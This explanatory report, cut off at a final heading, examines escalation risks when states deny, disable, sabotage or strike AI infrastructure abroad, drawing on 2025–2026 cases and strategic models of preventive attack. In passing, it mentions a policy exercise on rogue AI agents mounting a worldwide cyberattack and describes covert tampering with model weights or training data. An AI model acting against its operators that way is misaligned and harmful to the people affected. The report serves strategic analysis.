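# Escalation risks when states act against AI systems or AI infrastructure in other countries

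## What can one state do to AI systems in another, and what is escalation?

A government can act against an artificial intelligence (AI) system in another country by blocking the sale of chips, cutting off rented computing power, secretly tampering with a project, attacking its networks or bombing the building that houses it. Any of these acts could start a conflict or worsen an existing one. Strategists call the worsening of a conflict escalation. There are few precedents, but Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Much of the thinking about how such acts might lead to escalation comes from older subjects, above all nuclear strategy and the study of limited war.

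### What an AI system depends on

A finished AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work on one task for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, also takes chips, but far fewer for any single copy. Compute means the chips and the data centres that hold and power them.

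The chips need a lot of heavy equipment around them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports estimates from a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. They estimate that Project Rainier, an Indiana site that serves the AI company Anthropic, has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors and 751 megawatts of power. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* likens 100 megawatts to the demand of a city the size of Dayton, Ohio. The densest racks of chips need liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot run them without rebuilding, so an owner who loses a site cannot simply move the surviving chips to the nearest empty hall. Brookings notes that losing the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Replacements come slowly.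 The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that delivery times for transformers have grown from under a year to more than four years. A site also needs engineers who know how to keep it working and network links to its users.

Developers train a model at one site or a few closely linked ones because the chips constantly exchange results. A finished model is much less tied to a place, since anyone who copies the weights can run it elsewhere. Companies already run models in many countries because answers arrive faster from machines near the user. The damage from an attack therefore depends heavily on its timing. Destroying a training site halfway through a run might set the owner back months, or less if engineers have stored recent copies of the partly trained weights elsewhere. If the same site is destroyed a week after the run ends, the owner loses chips and buildings, but the model keeps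 running elsewhere.

Few countries have sites suitable for training AI models. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud facilities that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" whose machines mostly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. An attack meant to stop the development of a leading model would therefore fall on one of very few states, while an attack meant to interrupt a service could fall almost anywhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two leading states in AI both have nuclear weapons.

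### From refusing chips to bombing buildings

The mildest act is denial, in which a government forbids its companies to sell chips or rent computing power to a foreign customer. Remote disabling goes further because it takes away something the customer already uses. A government orders a manufacturer or cloud company to switch off hardware abroad, which the company can do only if it kept some control over the machines after the sale.

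Covert degradation means spoiling a project without the owner's knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on rivalry between states over AI, describes insiders who tamper with weights or training data, and hackers who quietly interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Openly damaging cyber operations erase data or shut down equipment, and the victim notices at once, though it may not learn who did it. Physical attacks use drones, missiles or explosives.

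The record of such acts is too short to put numbers on their effects, but the way each one works supports a rough comparison.

| Act | Visible to the target? | Reversible? | Likely to kill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips or cloud access | Yes, and usually public | Yes, by a change of policy, though lost time stays lost | No |
| Remote disabling of hardware | The effect at once, the cause perhaps later | Yes, while the seller's control still works | Only if hospitals or other vital services depend on the machines |
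| Covert degradation | No, if it succeeds | Largely, once the owner finds the fault and retrains | Seldom, and late: a spoiled model might fail in dangerous work |
| Openly damaging cyber operation | The effect yes, the author often not | Data from backups; broken equipment only by replacement | Possibly, through the failure of power or other services |
| Physical attack | Yes | Only by rebuilding, which can take years | Yes: staff, guards and neighbours |

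The table omits theft of model weights because theft leaves the owner's system running. Theft can still precede sabotage, since a state needs to know something about a project to sabotage it.

### Hosted abroad, controlled abroad

Suppose a company in state A owns a model and runs it in a data centre in state B, on chips that a company in state C designed and sold. People in A decide what the model does, and C keeps some influence through its export rules. A fourth state then bombs the data centre. B has suffered an attack on its territory and has probably lost citizens. A has lost a service, perhaps one its armed forces use, but its own territory was not hit. C may have lost only a customer, but if its companies also own the data centre, its public may well regard the strike as an attack on the nation. Users in other countries also lose the service and ask their own governments why.

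If C instead refuses to supply any more chips, A loses room to grow and B loses the business it built the site to attract. C may think it has only made a decision about its own goods.

The law does not settle which of these governments the system belongs to. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that states claim authority over a data centre based on both its location and its operator's nationality. Some states, including China, have passed laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever the machines are. Brookings warns that a host government may also be able to order a company to disclose data or alter its operations, and could use its control over costly sites as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. In the example, B could therefore itself act against A's model without sending anything across a border.

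Chinese companies rent computing power from American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against the practice. Its licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not where the data centre is, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule applies to sites that provide customers covered by the rule with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips can supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The department had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules because the provider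 ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift. The law firm also noted on November 18 that the rule would not be binding until it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whereas the Associated Press had reported that it took effect immediately. The US is in effect regulating machines in Malaysia to hold back companies in China, and the operator in Malaysia has to obtain the licence or give up the customer.

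### Four motives for the same act

A government may want to stop a rival from gaining a lead that it could never close. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, urges American officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In one of the *Infinite Potential* policy exercises run by the research organisation RAND, players' views on whether the first state to reach AGI would keep its advantage shaped how seriously they considered options that could make a crisis less stable.

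A state may also act because it fears the system itself. An out-of-control system acts against its operator's intentions and can do harm without any government ordering it to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the development of such systems as a reason for sabotage, alongside fear of a rival's advantage. Another exercise in the RAND series asked a mock National Security Council committee to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who or what was responsible emerged as a central need. In such cases, the host government may want the system shut down as much as the foreign government does. It may even agree to shut the system down itself, which a government racing for a lead would not.

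In wartime, a data centre can be part of the enemy's military infrastructure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute writes that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial power and server backbones as industry. Iran's state media justified the targeting of Amazon's site in Bahrain by saying the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

The remaining motive is to punish or coerce. Help Net Security reports that Iran later threatened to strike a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates, part of the American Stargate project, but did not carry out the strike. If such a threat works at all, it works only while the data centre is still standing.

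When the attacks end depends on the attacker's motive. A state trying to coerce another can stop when the other gives in, so it has reason to prefer acts it can undo. A state trying to deny a rival the lead in AI has to attack again whenever the rival rebuilds. The target can't tell from the damage, such as a disabled power transformer, which motive it faces.

### What counts as escalation

RAND's 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may put that threshold in different places. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of the missiles as a major escalation. Governments do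 not always know their own thresholds either. According to the monograph, American leaders probably could not say in advance how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites. Governments have even less experience with attacks on data centres.

For the same reason, the table's order, which runs roughly from least to most force, is a poor guide to what a target will find intolerable. A government may be angrier about losing most of its country's computing power to a remote command than about losing a single building to a drone. *Dangerous Thresholds* also objects to the familiar image of an escalation ladder, because nobody can fall up a ladder, while states often slide into a worse conflict without choosing to. It instead compares states to people crossing a steep slope with the worst outcome at the bottom.

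Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity, as when a state goes from denying a rival chips to destroying the rival's data centre. Horizontal escalation is a spread to new places, targets or parties, as when the rival responds by attacking data centres that the first state's companies run in a third country. Sources define these terms differently. *Dangerous Thresholds* counts an attack on a new category of target as vertical, while the Dutch research centre HCSS defines horizontal escalation to include spread across time and domain as well as place. The label matters less than whether anyone intended the escalation.

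Escalation is deliberate when a state knows its act will or may well cross a threshold and goes ahead anyway. For example, a government might discover that foreign sabotage has ruined its leading training run and bomb the saboteur's largest data centre, expecting the conflict to worsen.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state does something that it does not expect the other side to see as crossing a threshold. For example, a state might shut down a commercial data centre to halt a training run and consider this a limited step. If the same site handles the target's military intelligence, the target's commanders could conclude that an invasion is about to begin. Something similar happened in Korea in 1950, when United Nations forces advanced north without understanding that China would enter the war to stop them. China had tried to convey its intention, but too subtly, and did not realise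 that the United States had missed the warning.

In accidental escalation, nobody in command intended the event. For example, malicious code written to attack one AI company's network might spread beyond it and black out a city in a neutral country. On August 24, 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

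It is debatable how common the unintended kinds of escalation are. CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a fair warning against assuming that every incident will start a world war. The Korean case still counts as unintended escalation, however, because the governments that provoked China's intervention misjudged the situation and did not mean to provoke it, even though Chinese leaders authorised the intervention itself.

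Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A state can try to deter deliberate escalation by threatening punishment or by making sure the other side would gain nothing. Threats do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not know that it is about to cross a line and needs to be told. Reliable equipment, clear orders and disciplined forces help prevent accidental escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that these remedies can conflict, because measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and reassurance meant to prevent a misunderstanding may persuade the enemy that it can escalate safely.

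## What happened when states struck or cut off AI infrastructure abroad?

Iran's drone strikes of March 2026 appear to be the first military attack on the data centres of a large cloud company. Three other cases from 2025 and 2026 involved no violence. China questioned an American chipmaker about hidden off-switches, and the United States twice restricted foreigners' access to its AI technology.

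### Iran's drones and Amazon's data centres

AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran was striking the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other neighbours in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks that had just killed its supreme leader and other top officials. On Sunday, March 1, Amazon reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its data centres in the UAE, which then lost power. Amazon did not name the cause until late on Monday, when it wrote on its service dashboard that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. A drone strike "in close proximity" had damaged a third site, in Bahrain.

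The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. The strikes disrupted roughly 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment firms and food delivery companies in the region depended on those services. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon warned customers recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage", and the interruptions in both countries lasted at least ten days.

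Accounts of the Bahrain damage disagree. Some attribute it to falling debris, while the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed that they had targeted the site because it handled work for the US military. Amazon said in a statement, repeated by AFP, Bloomberg and The Record, that a drone had struck near the building. It is harder to establish whether the drone's operators were aiming at the building. The Guards' claim is the main evidence that they were, but the Guards had an obvious reason to present damage to a famous American company's property as a success. AFP also noted that stray weapons had hit a number of Gulf cities. The Bahrain damage is therefore best described as the result of a nearby strike that Iran said it intended. An accident is much less likely in the UAE, where drones directly hit two of Amazon's data centres.

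Iran's claim that it meant to hit the site matters for escalation whether or not it was true. A government that hits something by mistake can say so, and the victim may accept the excuse. Iran gave up that option when it said the strike was deliberate.

Amazon's Bahrain service was interrupted again amid drone activity, and the company did not immediately say whether a drone had hit its building or something nearby, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Amazon again asked customers to move their work to other regions. The Revolutionary Guards also published a list of American technology firms, which extended the threat from one company to much of the industry. The United States or Israel also reportedly struck a data centre inside Iran. If so, both sides came to treat computing sites as targets, though that alone would not mean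 that one strike was a response to the other.

### A war already under way

It is hard to say whether the strikes on Amazon's data centres widened the conflict. Commercial data centres were a new category of target, and under the definition in RAND's monograph on escalation, an attack on one is vertical escalation if either side considers it significant. But the war had already spread to the UAE and Bahrain, and the United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can separate Washington's response to the damaged data centres from its response to Iran's other attacks. The response that can be traced to the data centres came from Amazon, which made repairs and advised its customers.

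A peacetime attack would probably have some of the same effects. A few drones can disable a cloud site for a long time, and the harm spreads quickly to businesses that have no part in the conflict. Amazon took about two days to say publicly that drones were responsible, even during an air war in which everyone knew who was firing. After an unexplained data centre fire in peacetime, a government would face the same delay without an obvious suspect.

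Iran had lost its leader and was already fighting the United States, so adding Amazon to its targets added little to the risks it already faced. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime would have to weigh the risk of starting a war. The UAE and Bahrain were dealing with attacks on many places at once, whereas after a single peacetime strike, the host government and the owner's government would have to decide whether one building was worth fighting over.

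The strikes also do not show how a state would react to losing its most important AI project. The Gulf sites mainly provided ordinary cloud services to the region, and no leading model is known to have been in training there. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but it did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Iran may therefore not know whether it achieved its claimed military purpose.

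### China's suspicion of a hidden switch

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip began even though no one had disabled anything. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had made the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its performance low enough to meet the US export limits of the time. In April 2025 the US government still began requiring licences for the chip, which stopped sales until the government let them resume in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called the risk of "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden functions that would give an outsider access or control.

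The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry location tracking. It also said that unnamed American experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or "kill switch", and argued that adding one would create a weakness hackers could exploit. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

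A chip that reports its location helps the seller's government catch smugglers and leaves the owner free to use it, whereas a chip that can be shut down remotely gives that government power over the owner's whole data centre. The Chip Security Act, the American bill that worried Beijing, concerned location. But a buyer who cannot inspect every part of a chip may suspect that the seller has also included a way to shut it down, and the manufacturer's denials cannot completely remove that suspicion.

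China also had commercial reasons to complain. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about the H20 served that purpose whether or not officials believed it, so the case does not prove that they feared an American off-switch. It still suggests that remote disabling is limited as a policy tool, because buyers who suspect a switch exists can stop buying the chips, which leaves the seller's government with fewer machines to disable.

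### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the protections on the company's technology.

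The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so the public abroad had to rely on the company's summary.

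The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had first made the government several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

If Anthropic understood the US government's concern correctly, the order was prompted by a flaw in a product, not a dispute with any particular country. It applied to allies and rivals alike. But a company in Germany or Japan that had built its work around Fable 5 lost the model as suddenly as it would have in a hostile cut-off. Its government could distinguish the two only by the reason for the order, which the US government did not disclose. The US government and an American company made the agreement that restored the service, so foreign customers could do little but wait.

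The government also wanted to exclude only foreigners, but a practical difficulty inside one company turned the order into a worldwide shutdown. A government that plans to cut off one group of users may find that the provider cannot cut off that group alone.

### The November 2026 chip rule

On November 16, 2026, the US government acted openly against a rival when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule restricts large-scale rental of advanced chips abroad by companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Its text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explains that such computing power could train and run models that support foreign military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule took effect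 on publication on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule puts pressure on the companies that own the chips, but does not stop the chips from working. A foreign data centre that already supplies large amounts of computing power to the restricted customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving them. If it keeps serving them without one, it may be unable to buy American chips in future. The Bureau will judge applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

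The threshold also counts data centres that share computing work, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid it, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

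The potential loss to China is large. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These are forecasts, and the rule's actual effect depends on how many licences the Bureau grants and how hard it looks for evasion. Even a partly enforced rule could deprive Chinese AI developers of far more computing power than Iran's drones destroyed.

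The dispute could also spread to countries that have no part in the rivalry, which would be horizontal escalation, though only by economic means. The Bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia or Thailand could face American penalties over contracts between a local data centre and a Chinese customer.

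It is unclear what Washington meant to signal. The administration issued the rule the day President Donald Trump left for China to meet President Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, so the rule may have been meant as leverage. The same source describes domestic pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reports that his department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

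The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The firm also questions the rule's legal basis, because the Bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently believing it lacked the power to act without one.

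### How China has responded

Beijing replied within a day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of one country's law against conduct in another), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a statement printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry went further and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States insisted on going its own way. The ministry used "countermeasures" to mean retaliation in general, which is broader than the term's meaning in international law. The statement also called for consultation, set no deadline and did not specify what China would do.

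Two days later, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two sides should manage disagreements they could not settle at once, "to prevent conflicts from escalating". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* interprets the remark as a veiled reference to the chip rule. According to China's account of the meeting, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI. The two governments were due to hold their first talks on AI safety, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the chip dispute might affect them.

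On November 24, China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times. This was a first test of whether Beijing would retaliate, because the suspension was about to expire and China could have let it lapse. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for an earlier round of American chip controls, then suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The metals are used in products from chips to military equipment, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

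Beijing may still find the rule intolerable, despite its restraint so far. The 90 days have hardly begun, so existing customers may not yet have lost any computing power. China also has reasons to avoid escalating now, since the wider trade truce expires in January, Trump and Xi are to meet again in December, and Xi faces a Communist Party congress next year. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure goes further. China answered one cut-off with another in December 2024, which suggests that it can retaliate again.

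The apparent split in Washington may also have helped keep things calm. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said different US agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while the United States made up its mind. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that officials in Beijing blamed the new restrictions on divisions in the administration and so had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. A state that blames a decision on one faction can hope to have it reversed, so it has more reason to wait than if it believed the whole of the other government was determined to hold it back.

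### The cases compared

All four cases became public almost immediately, so they are a skewed sample. If a state has secretly sabotaged a rival's training run and the victim never noticed, no comparison can include that case.

| Case | Severity | Who was responsible? | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites, March 2026 | Damaged buildings and more than a week of disruption | Iran; whether it aimed at the Bahrain site remains uncertain | None known before the first strikes | Repairs and relocation of customers' work; any military response is inseparable from the wider war |
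| H20 dispute, from July 2025 | No proven interference | Nobody shown to have done anything; China suspected the US and Nvidia | American lawmakers had openly proposed location tracking | China summoned Nvidia and discouraged purchases |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Loss of two models for 19 days, worldwide | The US government, confirmed by an official | None; immediate effect | Anthropic accepted security commitments and the government lifted the order |
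| Chip rule, November 2026 | Possible loss of a large share of China's AI computing | The US government, openly | Published text, with 90 days for existing suppliers to seek licences | Conditional Chinese threat; no retaliation by November 24 |

How much a state would lose by responding explains its response better than the severity of the act does. China took action over the H20 without showing that anyone had tampered with a chip, yet it has so far only threatened to act over a rule that could deprive it of much of its computing power. Discouraging purchases of the H20 did Beijing little harm and helped Chinese chipmakers, while a new ban on metal exports would have endangered a truce that China wanted to keep.

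Time probably mattered as well. Until February, China can hope that Washington will soften the rule or grant generous licences, and retaliating now would make both less likely. The June order gave foreign users no such waiting period, and it ended before most governments could have organised a response.

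## Why might a government attack a rival's AI project before any war?

None of the governments in the cases of 2025 and 2026 attacked a rival's leading AI project. A government that did so in peacetime would probably be acting on a forecast that the project, though harmless so far, would leave it at the rival's mercy within a few years. Strategists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive one, which is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) focuses on preventive attack, which he sees as the path to conflict most closely tied to governments' decisions about AI. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the volume.

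### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would win should usually prefer a bargain that gives each what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. A state that is growing stronger can offer a fair division today, but it cannot bind itself to respect that division once it has the power to demand more, and no higher authority will enforce its promise. The other state may therefore decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

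Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, describes his work as a standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

In a simplified form that ignores the lower value people put on distant years, the declining state fights if

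W₁ > T + W₂

W₁ is what the declining state expects to gain from fighting now, minus what it would lose by fighting. T is the most that the rising state could give it before power shifts. W₂ is what the declining state could obtain after the shift, when its threat to fight gives it less bargaining power.

Suppose two states dispute land that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 20 percent chance after one year. War would cost it 5 in either case, so attacking now is worth 60 less 5, or 55. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole first year's yield of 10. After that, the declining state can extract only what a war would bring it, which is 20 percent of the remaining 90, less 5, or 13. Waiting is worth at most 23, so the declining state attacks. A lasting 60–40 split would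 have left both states better off, because both would have avoided the cost of war, but the rising state would have every reason to abandon the split in the second year.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 60 to 58 percent, waiting would be worth about 57 to that state, and it would keep the peace. The danger comes from shifts that are both large and fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* explains why AI might cause such a shift. AI systems already help engineers build their successors, and if this process speeds itself up, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. The rival might have little time to adapt or bargain.

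### Why nuclear weapons weaken the motive

In his own chapter of the 2025 volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to transform the balance between nuclear powers. If he is right, W₂ in the condition above would stay high. A state that can still destroy some of its enemy's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon doubts that even enormous economic growth from AGI would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

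The state with AGI could escape this situation only by destroying nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or by building an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or change how it delivers its weapons. Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He writes that the only rational policy under that assumption would be to destroy all AI work everywhere immediately.

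Fearon does accept that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory, and he mentions better targeting of American forces early in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A government might fear such a defeat even if it doesn't fear conquest. States without nuclear weapons have more to fear, but most of them are also less able to attack a superpower's data centres.

Leaders may not believe an argument about nuclear weapons even if it is sound. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies to Fearon that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, so two sides could draw opposite conclusions about which is ahead. Fearon himself considers mutual fear in a crisis a more likely danger than a planned nuclear first strike.

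### When would a strike pay?

A rough calculation helps to show which beliefs matter most. Assume that a government compares striking a rival's AI project with doing nothing. It strikes if

p × L × d > C + e × E

Here p is the chance that the project brings the rival dominance, L is the resulting loss, and d is the share of that loss that delay would avert. On the other side, C is the direct cost of the strike, e is the chance that the strike causes major escalation, and E is the loss from that escalation.

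This example uses p = 0.2, L = 100, d = 0.3, C = 1 and E = 200. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. The expected benefit is 6, and subtracting the direct cost leaves 5 to weigh against the risk of escalation. The strike is worthwhile only if e is below 5/200, or 2.5 percent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Strike pays only if the chance of major escalation is below |
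|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Chance of dominance halved, to 0.1 | 1% |
| Loss from dominance doubled, to 200 | 5.5% |
| Share averted by delay cut to 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Direct cost raised to 5 | 0.5% |
| Cost of escalation raised to 1,000 | 0.5% |

If p falls below about 3.3 percent, the strike is not worthwhile even when escalation is impossible. A government that fears domination as much as a major war, and treats the direct cost as negligible, will accept any risk of escalation smaller than p × d, which is 6 percent in the example. Under the example's original assumptions, whether the government should attack depends on whether the chance of major war is 1 percent or 5 percent, and no intelligence service can reliably tell those apart.

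The calculation also compares striking only with waiting. A government could instead negotiate, steal the technology or spend more on its own projects, and a strike would have to be better than all of those. In addition, e should include only the risk that the strike adds, since a tense rivalry carries some risk of war anyway.

### How likely is dominance?

A rival's project would bring it dominance only if the project succeeded and the rival turned the resulting AI into usable power before others caught up. If each step has an even chance, the probability of dominance, p, is only 0.25. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* stresses the second step, since the first state to build AGI would still have to make it perform valuable tasks at an acceptable cost, which might not always work.

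Fearon points to similar obstacles. A country with a brilliant weapon design still has to manufacture it, fund it and train its military to use it, and each stage involves people with conflicting interests. He suspects that the country that reorganised its defence industry best would gain the greatest military benefit.

There may also be no single moment at which one country wins. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes AI as a continuous technology in which no threshold confers a permanent advantage. It estimates that leading American models are only two or three months ahead of China's. If that is right, a government might worry less about a rival's breakthrough, because it could soon copy the advance. This reasoning would no longer hold if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a three-month lead was enough to win.

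The loss L depends on what the dominant state would do. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", it threatens another country's survival. A dominant United States might instead dictate terms of trade or settle territorial disputes in its favour. China would resent either outcome, but neither would justify as great a risk of nuclear war as a threat to its survival would.

### How much time would a strike buy?

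In one quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute, the strikes delay AI progress by roughly one to five years. The model starts with a forecast of each country's compute and assumes that software improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The delay is how much later a country reaches a given level of AI after losing part of its compute.

In the model, destroying as much as 90 percent of a country's existing compute has surprisingly little effect. The industry adds more capacity each year than the year before, so new chips soon replace the lost ones. Attacks that also damage chip production cause longer delays, but no scenario shows a delay of more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). By then the rival already has most of the chips it needs, and a strike cannot erase what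 its researchers have learned.

The victim can shorten the delay further. In one variant, its government gives 90% of the surviving compute to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After a lighter attack, the leading company could end up with more compute than if there had been no attack.

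These results depend heavily on the victim continuing to build on schedule. Private investors might refuse to fund new data centres after an enemy bombed the old ones, which would lengthen the delay unless the government funded them instead. The model also covers only attacks on compute, so it omits others such as the tampering with training runs described earlier. Its estimate that China will have about 9 percent of world compute by the time of the strike assumes that the United States will have partly closed off smuggling and remote access. The model is therefore best used as a rough guide to how quickly a determined country could recover.

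Attacks do the most damage in the model when they come early, but that is also when a government has the least evidence that the project threatens it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade. If a government waits for convincing proof, a strike may no longer achieve much.

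The share of the loss that a one-year delay averts depends on how far behind the attacker is. A country three months behind could use the year to take the lead. A country five years behind would only postpone the loss, unless it used the time to negotiate an agreement. The strike would make an agreement harder to reach, because it would give the victim new reasons to want powerful AI and to hide its work. A realistic value of d, the share averted, might therefore be close to zero for the weaker states that are most afraid.

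### What would a strike cost?

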